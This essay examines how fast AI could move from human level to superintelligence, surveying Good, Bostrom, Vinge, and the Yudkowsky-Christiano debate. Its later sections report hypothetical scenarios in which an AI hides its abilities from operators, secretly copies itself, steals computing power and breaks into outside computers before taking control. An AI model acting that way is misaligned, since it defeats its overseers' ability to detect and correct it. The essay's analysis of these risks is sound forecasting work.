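# Could AI go from human level to superintelligence in almost no time?

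## What is claimed when people say the jump could take no time?

Takeoff is the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system that does roughly all intellectual work about as well as a capable person. Superintelligence is a system far better than the best humans at nearly all of that work. Estimates of how long takeoff would last range from minutes to centuries. Some writers describe it as so quick that human-level AI and superintelligence would, for practical purposes, arrive together.

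Neither human level nor superintelligence has a sharp boundary, so anyone timing a takeoff has to say which threshold marks its start. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as AGI if it can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The expert surveys it reviews set a higher bar, machines that outperform humans at every task. Forecasts vary greatly with the wording. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires that the economy put the machines to work.

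### Good's argument

Most later claims about a quick takeoff rest on an argument by the British mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

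The early steps follow from the definition, because a machine that beats everyone at all intellectual work also beats them at designing machines. The last step doesn't follow from the definition alone, which doesn't specify how much better each new machine would be than the one before, or whether the next gain would take more or less effort.

Good's passage also gives no length of time, so it fits an explosion that lasts an afternoon as well as one that lasts fifty years. It starts from a machine that is already superintelligent, so strictly it describes what happens after a takeoff. Later writers moved the starting point down to human-level AI. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use "intelligence explosion" for a chain of events in which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. The change is natural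 enough, because people with ordinary human brains do AI research today, and a machine that matches capable people at all intellectual work could do it too.

### How developers make a model, and what AI research is

The leading AI systems today are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. These values are set during a training run, in which a cluster of computers repeatedly feeds the network text, code and images, compares its predictions with the real data, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Each adjustment starts from the values produced by the previous one. For the largest models, a training run now often lasts months.

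Developers then tune the model by training it further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings of its answers, and on mathematics or programming problems where a computer can check the result. They also add software that lets the model search the web, run programs, keep notes or start more copies of itself. A developer can change this software in an afternoon without changing the model's parameters, but a new idea about how the network should learn usually has its full effect only after another training run.

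AI research is the work of improving any of this. A researcher thinks of a change, writes the code, tries it on a small model, reads the results and decides whether to include the change in the next large training run. An AI system does AI research when it carries out those tasks itself. Once AI can do all of them, the process becomes a loop. In each round of improvement, a system produces a better system, which then takes over the work. Sarma and colleagues regard how much AI speeds up AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability.

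Older writing pictured the loop differently. *Hard Takeoff*, a 2008 blog post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes an AI that rewrites its own cognitive algorithms. A reader objected in the comments that a working AI's code would probably be short and already efficient. He thought the "mind" would consist mostly of a vast number of learned coefficients, which the AI might understand no better than people understand their own brains. Another reader replied that this made little difference because, for an AI, building a new AI and improving itself are pretty much the same thing.

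The objector described modern models well. The reply also holds, but it leaves out the time needed for training. Unlike an edited program, a successor that has to learn its parameters from scratch needs a training run.

### Bostrom's classes and his ratio

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified the jump, which he calls a takeoff, by how long it lasts. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. (Weeks fall between fast and moderate.) The categories reflect how much people could do in the meantime. Over decades they could adapt and build institutions, but in a few hours they would barely have time to deliberate.

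Others divide the scale differently. LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, has an entry on takeoff that defines "hard" takeoff as taking minutes to months and "soft" takeoff as taking years or decades. A three-month takeoff is therefore hard under this scheme and moderate under the other, so two people who disagree about the label may expect the same thing.

Bostrom's account of what sets the speed is a ratio:

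rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter with that effort. If optimization power doubles while recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows twice as fast, but if both double, the pace does not change.

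He expects the top of the ratio to grow in two stages. First, AI reaches human level and its new abilities attract money and talent. Later, it reaches what he calls the crossover, after which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. From then on, a smarter system puts more effort into improving itself, which makes it smarter still. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential, and each doubling takes as long as the one before. Under stronger assumptions, the equation has a finite-time singularity, meaning that the modeled intelligence passes every finite level before a fixed date.

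Bostrom thinks the bottom of the ratio may also shrink. If everything is ready except one last insight, a small discovery could release a large gain. A system that has just learned to read well could take in the contents of the internet, and its owners could buy more chips. He expects other ways of raising intelligence to be slower. Genetic enhancement has to wait for children to grow up. Organisations improve by perhaps a couple of percent a year despite enormous effort, and because people run them at a human pace, it is hard to imagine them producing anything faster than a slow takeoff.

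Bostrom concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one, because effort will probably rise and difficulty will probably fall, but he does not rule out a slow one. He admits that a change of this size and speed has no precedent outside myth and religion.

That conclusion is weaker than people sometimes suggest, because "fast or moderate" covers everything from minutes to years. The ratio can't narrow the range by itself, since Bostrom gives no unit for measuring intelligence, and without one we can't use the ratio to calculate a duration. The ratio is useful for sorting arguments, because any reason to expect a quick takeoff has to be a reason to expect more effort or less difficulty.

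### Four versions of the claim

"It could take no time" can mean at least four things.

**Literally zero time.** On this reading, no time would pass while a human-level system became superintelligent. None of the writers best known for predicting a sudden takeoff defends this. The closest wording is from the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence would throw away all the previous rules, "perhaps in the blink of an eye". But he hedged with "perhaps" and was describing how the change would look "from the human point of view".

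Vinge's other timescales are longer. He mentions major changes "in a matter of hours" and credits that picture to a fellow novelist, Greg Bear. When he asks in his own voice what the world will be like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the machines wake up, he answers that we will be in the post-human era. He expects developments that people once put a million years away to happen "in the next century". Yudkowsky is equally careful and says outright that he does not mean an equation that literally reaches infinity after a finite time.

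One version of the claim is that the jump would take minutes to days of clock time. Bostrom's fast class is the standard statement of it, though he argues only that the fast and moderate classes together are likelier than the slow one. Yudkowsky went further in a long 2008 exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson, predicting a jump on a timescale of "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". He thought the resulting system would be far smarter than anything else around and could quickly deliver technology that would take humans decades. Hanson also expected very fast change eventually but, according to AISafety.info's summary, thought it would be more gradual and spread across many projects.

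In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky contrasts the roughly five million years it took hominid brains to grow fivefold with an AI that spreads onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. The five minutes cover only acquiring the computers, and he does not say the whole takeoff would be that fast.

In the same post, Yudkowsky denies that anyone can calculate the course of a takeoff. A commenter named Phil objected that someone who cannot make quantitative predictions should not say that the jump might take an hour or a day but not six months. Yudkowsky replied that predicting an asteroid's exact path is a different problem from estimating the size of the narrow "keyhole" it must pass through to hit the Earth. He argued that the speeds that feel gradual to people are a similarly small part of an enormous range of possible speeds, so an AI would most likely improve either so slowly that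 it gets stuck or so quickly that people see an explosion.

This explains his confidence, but the confidence has little to do with hours in particular. The argument needs some view of how the possible speeds are distributed, and Phil pointed out that the process starts out tied to human timescales, because people do all the early work and AI would go on relying on them for parts. Even if Yudkowsky is right about the keyhole, that only supports "faster than people are used to", and the claim that the jump would take hours needs a separate argument.

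**Some people mean that humans would have no chance to notice and respond.** Bostrom writes of a fast takeoff, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." This claim is about whether people could react, more than how many days the takeoff would last. Another commenter on *Hard Takeoff* thought a takeoff was unlikely to take as long as six months, but said he would not expect people to be able to react even then, because the AI could probably stay hidden until it could take control very suddenly.

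So this version can be true of a takeoff far too long for Bostrom's fast class. It can also be false of a short one, since a society that has watched AI approach human level for years and prepared for the next step might do a good deal in two days. Phil had something like this in mind when he said that "hard takeoff", to him, meant a jump without warning. He reasoned that if an AI has to be clever enough to rewrite an AI textbook before it can take off, people might get years or decades of warning.

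**One claim is that there would be no interval, because the first human-level system would already be superintelligent.** This doesn't require rapid progress after human-level AI arrives. Computers already have speed, memory and the ability to run copies of a program, so a computer that gained the missing quality of thought may exceed people at once. Vinge imagines the researchers' surprise: "But all our previous models were catatonic! … We were just tweaking some parameters". Yudkowsky says that getting AI right could mean high-grade thought "suddenly dropped into computer time". He supports this with arguments about processor speeds, the small biological gap between chimpanzees and humans, and unused computing power.

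Neither man gives a duration for this. The claim is that a system crosses two thresholds in one step, so no time passes between them, and the years of work that led up to the step do not count. This version also does not depend on Good's loop. According to AISafety.info, Yudkowsky came to think that ordinary improvement of AI by human developers might produce a big enough leap before self-improvement began.

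Apart from literal zero, these are serious claims, and each can be true when the others are false. A six-month takeoff that nobody detects would leave no time to respond, but it would last far longer than minutes or days. The first human-level system might already be superintelligent but arrive after a decade of visible progress, with plenty of warning and no takeoff to measure. A three-day takeoff could pass through a real stage of human-level AI, observed by people who had planned for it.

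## What does takeoff speed measure, if not seconds?

The clock time of a takeoff depends on how many rounds of improvement separate human-level AI from superintelligence, and on how long each round takes. The generation time of a round is the clock time from the moment one system takes over the work until its successor does. If it takes *n* rounds to get from one level to the other, the total time *T* is

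T = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ

where g₁ is the generation time of the first round, g₂ that of the second, and so on. This is bookkeeping, and it holds whatever anyone believes about AI, because each round starts at the moment the previous one ends. A hundred rounds of a week each take almost two years, and two rounds of a week each take a fortnight.

The total can come close to zero in three ways. One is to need very few rounds. If the first human-level system is already superintelligent, *n* is zero and so is the total. If a single round separates the two levels, the takeoff lasts as long as that round.

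Another way is to make every round extremely short. A takeoff can't be shorter than its longest round. If forty-nine rounds last a second each and a fiftieth includes a three-month training run, the takeoff lasts at least three months.

The remaining way is to do in parallel what people now do in sequence. Suppose a round consists of ten experiments that take a day each. If the experiments are independent, a laboratory with enough computers can run them all on the same day. If researchers need the result of each experiment to design the next, the round takes ten days however many computers they have. If only four of the ten depend on each other like this, the round takes four days. Parallel work therefore shortens a round without making any single task faster. It might also reduce the number of rounds, if a laboratory can combine in one new system the improvements it would otherwise have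 spread over several. It can't shorten a chain of serial steps, where each step has to wait for the one before it to finish.

### Two takeoffs of thirty days

Suppose two laboratories both reach human-level AI on day 0 and superintelligence on day 30. In the first, the human-level system designs one successor and spends the month training it. In the second, each system produces a slightly better one within a day, and this happens thirty times. Bostrom classifies takeoffs only by duration, so both would fall in the same class.

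Until day 30, the strongest finished system in the single-round laboratory is the human-level one. The staff can study it for a month, but its behaviour may be a poor guide to that of a far more capable successor. They can also get some warning by testing half-trained versions of the successor, though the later tuning and the software that lets the model act are added only at the end.

The staff of the thirty-round laboratory see twenty-nine intermediate systems. If a dangerous tendency first appears in the system of day 15, and a careful test takes three days, they learn about it on day 18 and have twelve days left. By then, a system three generations newer is doing the work. If they finished the test before every handover, each round would take four days and the whole takeoff would take 120. The same rule would add only three days to the single-round takeoff.

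More rounds give people more warning, but the warning is hard to use when the rounds are this short. If a decision takes a week of meetings, seven rounds pass before it is made. The staff in the thirty-round laboratory can also follow the work for less time, because a system above human level does the designing from the second day. In the single-round laboratory, the designer stays at human level all month, so capable people can at least try to check its work.

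CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, explains why takeoff speed matters using the example of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a language model to ignore its restrictions. When developers discover a jailbreak now, they fix it in the next version of the model. They could keep doing this in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one they might have to find every such weakness before release, because the system could become too powerful to modify safely before a fix was ready.

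Developers can fix a problem in the next version only if there is a next version and they have time to prepare the fix. The single-round takeoff has no next version before superintelligence, while the thirty-round takeoff has twenty-nine, but a fix must take less than a day to go into the very next one. If the thirty rounds took a month each, developers would have both the versions and the time, and the takeoff would last two and a half years.

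### Smooth progress can be very fast

The thirty-round takeoff advances in small steps and the single-round takeoff in one large jump, yet both reach superintelligence on the same day. Whether progress is continuous (free of large jumps) is a separate question from how long it takes. A takeoff consisting of a single ten-year round would end in a huge jump but still take ten years.

A takeoff can be continuous and still very fast. The blog post *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, where any two points a millimetre apart are at nearly the same height, but the slope is too steep for anyone to want to ski down. The post discusses the researcher Tom Davidson's model of what people had been calling a "slow" takeoff. He predicted about three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could do all of them, with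 significantly superhuman AI within another year. Progress in that forecast is continuous, but most institutions would still find it very hard to keep up.

### A jump to human level or a jump from it

Two people who both predict a "hard takeoff" may also be thinking of different stages of AI development. The researcher Ben Garfinkel coined the terms "sudden emergence" and "explosive aftermath" to distinguish them. Issawiki's *Sudden emergence* describes the hypothesis that AI systems remain mostly inconsequential until development jumps to an extremely capable one, which is a discontinuity *to* AGI. Its companion entry, *Explosive aftermath*, covers the hypothesis that once the first highly capable system exists, AI improves extremely rapidly to superintelligence, which is a discontinuity *from* AGI.

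The sum of generation times starts at human-level AI, so it excludes the time taken to get there. Unless the jump to human level overshoots and lands at superintelligence, the sum is small only if the aftermath is explosive. A laboratory might go from a useless prototype to a human-level system in a month and then need twenty more years to reach superintelligence. Or AI might improve visibly for decades and then go from human level to superintelligence in a week. Evidence that progress towards human level has been smooth counts against a sudden emergence, but it doesn't show how long the later rounds of improvement would take.

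### Christiano's doublings and Yudkowsky's three seconds

In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test for takeoff speed that needs no measure of intelligence. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, quotes his test, which counts a takeoff as slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He added that an eight-year doubling should also come before a two-year one.

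World output grows by 3 or 4% a year, which doubles it in roughly twenty years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. In a slow takeoff, growth would therefore stay at around 19% for several years before rising further. In a fast takeoff, it would go from fairly ordinary rates to 100% without such a period. The word "complete" rules out counting three ordinary years followed by a year of doubling as a slow takeoff. Output also doubles over those four years, but they end at the same time as the one-year doubling.

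Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still bring faster economic growth than any on record. His test depends on the order of two economic changes, so it doesn't measure the time between human-level AI and superintelligence.

Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay line by line in September 2021, and the two then argued about it in a long online chat. In the published record (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky rejects the idea that a fast takeoff would first show up as spectacular growth. He expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He says he is happy to argue that no four-year doubling of economic output will come before the first one-year doubling, if an AI that transforms the solar system within days counts as a one-year doubling.

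The three seconds describe the moment when the effects reach everyone else, not the length of the takeoff. Elsewhere in his comments, Yudkowsky sketches how an AI might get to that point. A company uses an AI on a dozen internal experiments, then has the next generation work on itself. The resulting AI is better at building AIs and rebuilds itself again. The staff get excited, give the project ten times as much computing time and debate whether to tell an outsider. The next system is more deeply general and realises that it should hide its abilities. It sets up a secret copy elsewhere on the internet, which steals computing power, runs experiments and eventually becomes superintelligent.

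He stresses that this is only one possibility, and he gives no dates. But the story includes about half a dozen successive systems, a debate among the staff and an unknown number of experiments, which could not all happen in three seconds. He does suggest that AI that is mediocre at improving itself might come a month, or possibly an hour, before AI that is great at it.

Yudkowsky also explains why the outside world might see nothing until the end. An AI that could hide 95% of its activity would do nothing suspicious, because it wouldn't want its operators to catch it. It could act once it was certain of hiding everything. On this account, the visible catastrophe comes when the AI is ready to strike, which may be long after it has become superintelligent. The three seconds are therefore compatible with a takeoff that lasts an afternoon or a year.

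### What each man could answer

Christiano's main reply is that he expects AI systems to become steadily more useful to researchers, so they should start doing more of the work of improving AI than people do when the two are about equally fast. He expects AI's impact to take about a year to double at that point. He argues that before AI could double its ability in ten seconds, it could presumably double it in a month, and that it would already have overtaken people by that stage.

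He makes the same argument about the takeoff as a whole. If some system could "foom" in a day (the participants' slang for a runaway burst of self-improvement), there would have been a system years earlier that could do it in a month, "so that would have been the one to foom". The argument also implies that a system needing a year would have come earlier still. The takeoff that happens would be roughly the slowest one that works, because the first system able to complete it would do so before a faster one existed.

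This seems to me the best argument in the exchange against a takeoff of hours, but it assumes that people try the earlier systems as soon as they can. Christiano accepts this, and says a hard takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI for AI research, or can't for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day change their minds. In that case, a slow takeoff would have been possible for years, but nobody would have started it.

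Yudkowsky thinks similar gaps could open without any refusal, because important inventions often come from parts of a field where few people are investing. His examples are the Wright brothers' aircraft, the first nuclear reactor and AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. He thinks a decisive AI might likewise be an odd prototype, developed while the rest of the industry spends trillions on something slightly different. Christiano replies that individual projects make sudden gains all the time, but the best system in a crowded field rarely does, because the leading teams have already made the easy improvements.

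Yudkowsky's other reply is that a gradual change can have a sudden effect when it crosses a threshold. In a nuclear reactor, each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others, and the multiplication factor is the average number of further splits that each split causes. Suppose a thousand atoms split at the start. After ten thousand generations, fewer than one would be splitting if the factor were 0.999, but about 22 million would be if it were 1.001. The factor can rise from one value to the other without a jump. Yudkowsky can therefore agree with Christiano that mediocre self-improvement will come before great self-improvement, and still deny that the mediocre kind would last for years or have much effect.

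The comparison shows that a smooth change in a system can produce an abrupt change in its behavior, but it is much weaker evidence about clock time. At a factor of 1.001, the reaction takes 693 generations to double, which can happen very quickly because each neutron generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second. If each generation were a month-long round of AI improvement, the same doubling would take 58 years. An AI process might cross its threshold with a larger factor, but we would still need to know the generation time to say how long its growth would take.

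Christiano imagines AI making all of AI research twice as fast, then twice as fast again after six months, and again after another three. These intervals are doubling times, which measure how quickly the research speeds up. Six months might contain many generations or only part of one, so doubling times can't simply be used as generation times in the calculation.

### Ability in the laboratory and effects outside it

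The two men also disagree about whether powerful AI would affect the economy early enough for its economic effects to be a useful measure. Yudkowsky thinks regulation and slow-moving institutions would hold back most of the gains. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day helps very little if approval to sell it takes years. He says a company about to end the world might have the technology for a true self-driving car but still be a few years away from getting permission to sell it.

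Christiano answers that there is plenty to improve in factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and data centres. Some governments may forbid construction, but he thinks it unlikely that all of them would.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish between forecasting technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society, and say that much apparent disagreement about AGI comes from mixing them up. The same distinction applies to takeoff. A superintelligent system that exists only on a laboratory's computers adds nothing to world output. Ordinary AI that businesses adopt everywhere might raise growth a great deal without any system becoming superintelligent. Christiano's test is a reasonable way to measure AI's effects outside the laboratory, which many people care about, but it could produce a result years before a takeoff or only after one had finished.

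Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, thinks world output is a poor guide even to AI's most important effects. He prefers to focus on the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. This could come when a dangerous system goes into use, when it finishes training, or years earlier, if weaker AI has already changed events for the worse. He expects people to lose their influence gradually.

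Economic growth and loss of control both follow from advances in AI, but they may require different abilities and take different amounts of time. AI has to spread through a large part of the economy to raise growth, but it only has to neutralise its opposition to take control. Kokotajlo compares this with the European empires. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas directly and dominated the oceans, and other societies could do little to reverse it. Yet world output was still on roughly the path it had followed since antiquity, and growth didn't really pick up until around 1850.

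He warns against relying heavily on that comparison, which is loose because the conquests took centuries and were obvious to the people being conquered. But it does show that power can change hands on a huge scale before economic growth rates change. Kokotajlo reports that Christiano was unconvinced. Christiano expected companies to develop and release AI products much faster than earlier technologies, so the economy could speed up in the months or years before substantially better systems arrived.

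### How long people take to respond

If the worry is loss of control, the takeoff should be compared with the time people need to react. They have to notice that something has happened, find out what caused it, agree on a response and carry it out. They are too late if this takes longer than the interval between the first sign they recognise and the point of no return. That interval may be much shorter than the takeoff if the AI conceals its progress, or much longer if the signs appear well before human-level AI.

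How often people check on AI progress also matters. A thirty-day takeoff that began on a random date would have about a one in twelve chance of overlapping with a yearly check. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if AI with transformative abilities emerges in the late 2020s, and recommend tracking several indicators in real time. They also suggest agreeing in advance on what should make governments revise their assumptions, such as AI systems that can complete software projects of several weeks on their own.

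Suppose that on day 10 of a thirty-day takeoff, a company outside the laboratory notices that someone has broken into its computers. The company needs a week to trace the break-in to the laboratory's AI, and the laboratory needs another week to confirm this and tell the government. The government finds out on day 24 and has six days left to decide what to do. Between day 10 and day 24, the thirty-round laboratory replaces its AI with a new system fourteen times.

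If each of those two steps took 14 days instead, the government would hear on day 38, eight days after the laboratory reached superintelligence. People who believed a takeoff was under way would probably hurry. But they would also face a harder decision than whether to file a report, and perhaps an AI trying to mislead them.

If a response takes weeks, it matters little to people outside the laboratory whether a takeoff lasts an hour or a week, because either would be over before they understood what was happening. A laboratory can shorten its own response by making some decisions beforehand. If the thirty-round laboratory had a rule that the loop stops whenever a new system fails a test, and the test took minutes, it would not need a meeting on day 15 to decide whether to stop. The rule would only help with dangers that someone had thought to test for, and only while the test still worked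 on systems cleverer than the people who wrote it.

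## Could the first human-level AI already be superintelligent?

If the first AI to reach human level is already far beyond it, a takeoff needs no rounds of improvement. How likely this is depends partly on how far apart ordinary and outstanding people are in ability, because AI development could skip a small gap more easily than a large one.

### How wide is the human range?

Yudkowsky draws intelligence as a line with a mouse at one end, then a chimpanzee, then the village idiot and Einstein almost at the same point, and a lot of empty space beyond them. People tend to picture a line that runs only from the village idiot to Einstein. According to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, some people conclude from Yudkowsky's line that if it takes little engineering to get from the village idiot to Einstein, AI should pass through the human range very quickly.

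In the online discussion *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, one contributor uses figures from Wechsler's 1935 work to argue that the range of human ability is narrow. In those figures, for abilities with a natural unit, such as running speed, the best person in a thousand is often only two or three times as good as the worst.

AI Impacts thinks the range of human ability is wide. Shockley found in 1957 that the most productive researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one Putnam mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100.

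The other argument for the narrow view is that all human brains share nearly the same design, so small changes must separate a mediocre mind from a brilliant one. AI Impacts replies that breaking a random part makes most machines worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. Similarly, harmful mutations may explain much of the variation in ability between people. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, yet AI did not quickly surpass living people after it surpassed the abilities of a dead person years ago.

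All these figures compare people with one another, so they don't measure how much engineering it would take to get an AI from one level to the next. Intelligence may not even fall on a single scale, as *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues. The similarity of human brains is weak evidence that AI would cross the range of human ability quickly. Records of how long machines have taken to cross it are a better guide.

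### What hominid brains suggest

The difference between chimpanzees and people is the best-known evidence that modest changes to a mind can have enormous effects. Yudkowsky (2013) builds much of his case on it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. The paper is about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much a mind gains when it uses its abilities to make itself bigger, faster or better designed. If each gain leads to a much smaller one, the process slows to a stop. If the returns are large and come quickly, there is an intelligence explosion.

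Yudkowsky thinks the history of our ancestors shows no sign of diminishing returns. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. It also worked by random mutation, without foresight, so researchers who understand what they are changing should do better.

He also argues from brain size. Human brains are about four times as large as those of chimpanzees and use roughly 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking brought almost no benefit, natural selection would favor using less energy, and brains would shrink. Instead they grew, so better brain "algorithms" must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. For example, when lighting becomes cheaper to run, people may buy so much more of it that they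 spend more in total.

This counts against the view that every step up in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware. Yudkowsky admits that we can infer very little about quantities from it. Most of the difference between chimpanzees and people probably lies in the algorithms, and brain size correlates only weakly with IQ, at about 0.3. A brain 25% larger than average can't be enough for superintelligence, because some people already have brains that large.

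People landed on the Moon partly because they have language and could build on what others had written down, which chimpanzees can't do. If learning to pass on knowledge was a threshold that a species crosses only once, the next improvement to the brain might bring a much smaller gain. Yudkowsky replies that people may have only just crossed that threshold, since AI systems could copy themselves and transfer whole skills.

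AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* makes a stronger objection, which is that evolution selected for the ability to survive and get on in a group, not for science or engineering. By that measure, it isn't clear that humans improved on earlier hominids more than those hominids had improved on their own ancestors. If evolution had selected for human-like achievement all along, it could probably have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were human-like but somewhat less capable. The apparent jump would then be a side effect of what evolution selected for.

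AI developers do aim directly at the useful abilities, so they should get somewhat less capable versions first. Yudkowsky's point about growing brains still holds, because it shows that some kind of thinking kept being useful. But the kind that helps an animal outwit its rivals may not be the kind that helps it do physics.

Even if he is right about the returns, his scenario still includes a period in which the AI is improving itself but is not yet superintelligent. He says this period "might be months or years, or days or seconds". The hominid evidence is therefore a reason to expect few rounds of improvement rather than none.

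### One training run from below to above

Each training run produces one finished system, so capability rises in steps from one system to the next. Suppose the human range is ten points wide on some scale. If each new system gains four points, two or three systems will land inside the range. If each gains twenty, a system five points below the range could be followed by one five points above it, and no finished system would be at human level.

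The model would still pass through the human range during training. If it gained its twenty points at a steady rate over a three-month run, it would spend about six weeks in that range, although nobody would be using it to do research.

A step of that size would probably need a new method or a sudden increase in computing power. One suggestion is that intelligence rests on a single simple idea, so whoever finds it will gain nearly everything at once. AI Impacts lists some reasons to think so, such as that intelligence evolved relatively quickly. But people have invented many simple things, and large jumps have been rare. Developers may also have already found the idea in today's neural networks and only need more hardware, which usually arrives gradually.

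So far, models have scored within the human range, at least on technical tests. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise*, from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, places people and models on one scale using benchmarks, standard sets of test questions, mostly in science and other technical subjects. The best models passed the average person in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in 2025. If the trend continues in a straight line, they will pass the top human performers in October 2027, about five years after they passed the average person.

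Most of the human groups in that comparison have only two to four scores each, and matching an expert on well-defined questions is much easier than doing the expert's job. Still, models have been inside the range for several years, which we would not expect if it were so narrow that one training run normally jumped over it.

### A thousand copies on the first day

Training a large model takes far more computing power than running it. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips and each copy needs 100 chips to run. When training ends, the same chips can run a thousand copies. If the method that produces human-level AI also needs much less computing power than people expected, the world may already have enough chips to run vast numbers of copies. A hardware overhang is this situation, in which enough chips exist before anyone has found the method.

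AI Impacts thinks the argument rests on a confusion. All software is easy to copy, and a new audio player can spread to millions of computers without causing a jump, because it replaces one that was only slightly worse. If human-level AI suddenly appeared in a world with nothing close to it, the copies would make a big difference, but its appearance would already be a jump, which the copies would only amplify. In practice, developers now fill their chips with the immediate predecessors of whatever model comes next.

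A thousand human-level systems also might not amount to one superintelligence. Yudkowsky himself ranks the quantity of minds below their size and speed, and puts quality above all three. No number of chimpanzees can do a person's intellectual work, and he says that people who merely thought faster would not be superintelligences. An overhang could give a developer an enormous workforce overnight, but that workforce would still have to create a better kind of mind.

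### When the weakest ability catches up

The argument from uneven abilities doesn't require any jump. If human-level AI has to match people at everything, it arrives only when the last ability reaches human level. By then, the others have had years to improve beyond that level. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars, which may be much better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough to drive everywhere.

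The table below uses invented dates for four abilities.

| Ability | Matches a capable person | Far exceeds the best people |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 2022 | 2024 |
| Mathematics | 2024 | 2027 |
| Programming | 2025 | 2028 |
| Learning an unfamiliar job | 2030 | 2032 |

If human-level AI must have all four abilities, it arrives in 2030. Definitions of superintelligence usually cover "nearly all" intellectual work, and if three of the four abilities are enough, superintelligence arrives in 2028, two years before human-level AI. If AI had learned to pick up unfamiliar jobs in 2028, both would arrive that year.

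These results depend on allowing an exception in one definition but not in the other. If both require all four abilities, the interval runs from 2030 to 2032, and it can never be shorter than the time the last ability takes to go from human level to far above it. If both allow the same exception, the interval runs from 2025 to 2028. The machines and the dates are the same in every case. Anyone who called this a takeoff of zero length would be ignoring several years of steady improvement in AI's programming ability.

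Real measurements are similarly uneven. The same policy lab's *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) measures several groups of abilities separately. In scientific knowledge and reasoning, models have probably passed every human group, from average people to committees of experts. In "agentic" work, which means carrying out long tasks, the best models reached the level of skilled generalists around summer 2026 and may pass committees of experts by mid-2027. In "fluid intelligence", which mostly means abstract puzzles, they are forecast to reach the level of experts in spring 2027 and pass top performers by mid-2028.

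In six of ten runs of the researchers' statistical model, the first human-level AI was already superintelligent. In the other four, AI was about to pass every human group at agentic work while still below the average person at abstract puzzles. If either result is right, AI could be superhuman in some areas well before it is human-level in all of them. However, the data are limited, with only 6% of the possible scores available, and the science tests reward broad recall more than the ability to do research.

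AI Impacts objects that uneven abilities appear whenever one technology replaces another, and that they rarely produce large jumps. People can also use a new technology's strengths before it fully replaces the old one. Drivers already use computers to navigate, so self-driving cars won't bring a sudden improvement in navigation. Some strengths are harder to use this way. If a computer reacts much faster than a person but can't drive safely, a human driver can't use its speed.

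### How long machines took to cross the range

AI Impacts has looked up how long AI took to cross the human range in particular tasks. For chess, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) counts from a 1957 program to 2006, when the best program's rating passed that of Garry Kasparov, the highest-rated human player. A computer had beaten him in a match in 1997, but winning one match doesn't make a program the stronger player overall. For Go, Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that the crossing took more than thirty years. The table adds draughts, from the project's page on the human range, StarCraft, from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020), and ImageNet, from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020).

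| Task | From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner, 1957 | above the best human rating, 2006 | about 49 years |
| Go | beginner, by 1987 | best in the world, 2017 | over 30 years |
| Draughts | good amateur, 1952 | world class, 1994 | about 40 years |
| StarCraft (a video game) | beginner, 1998 | high professional | about 21 years |
| ImageNet (labelling photographs) | untrained person | trained person | 3 years |

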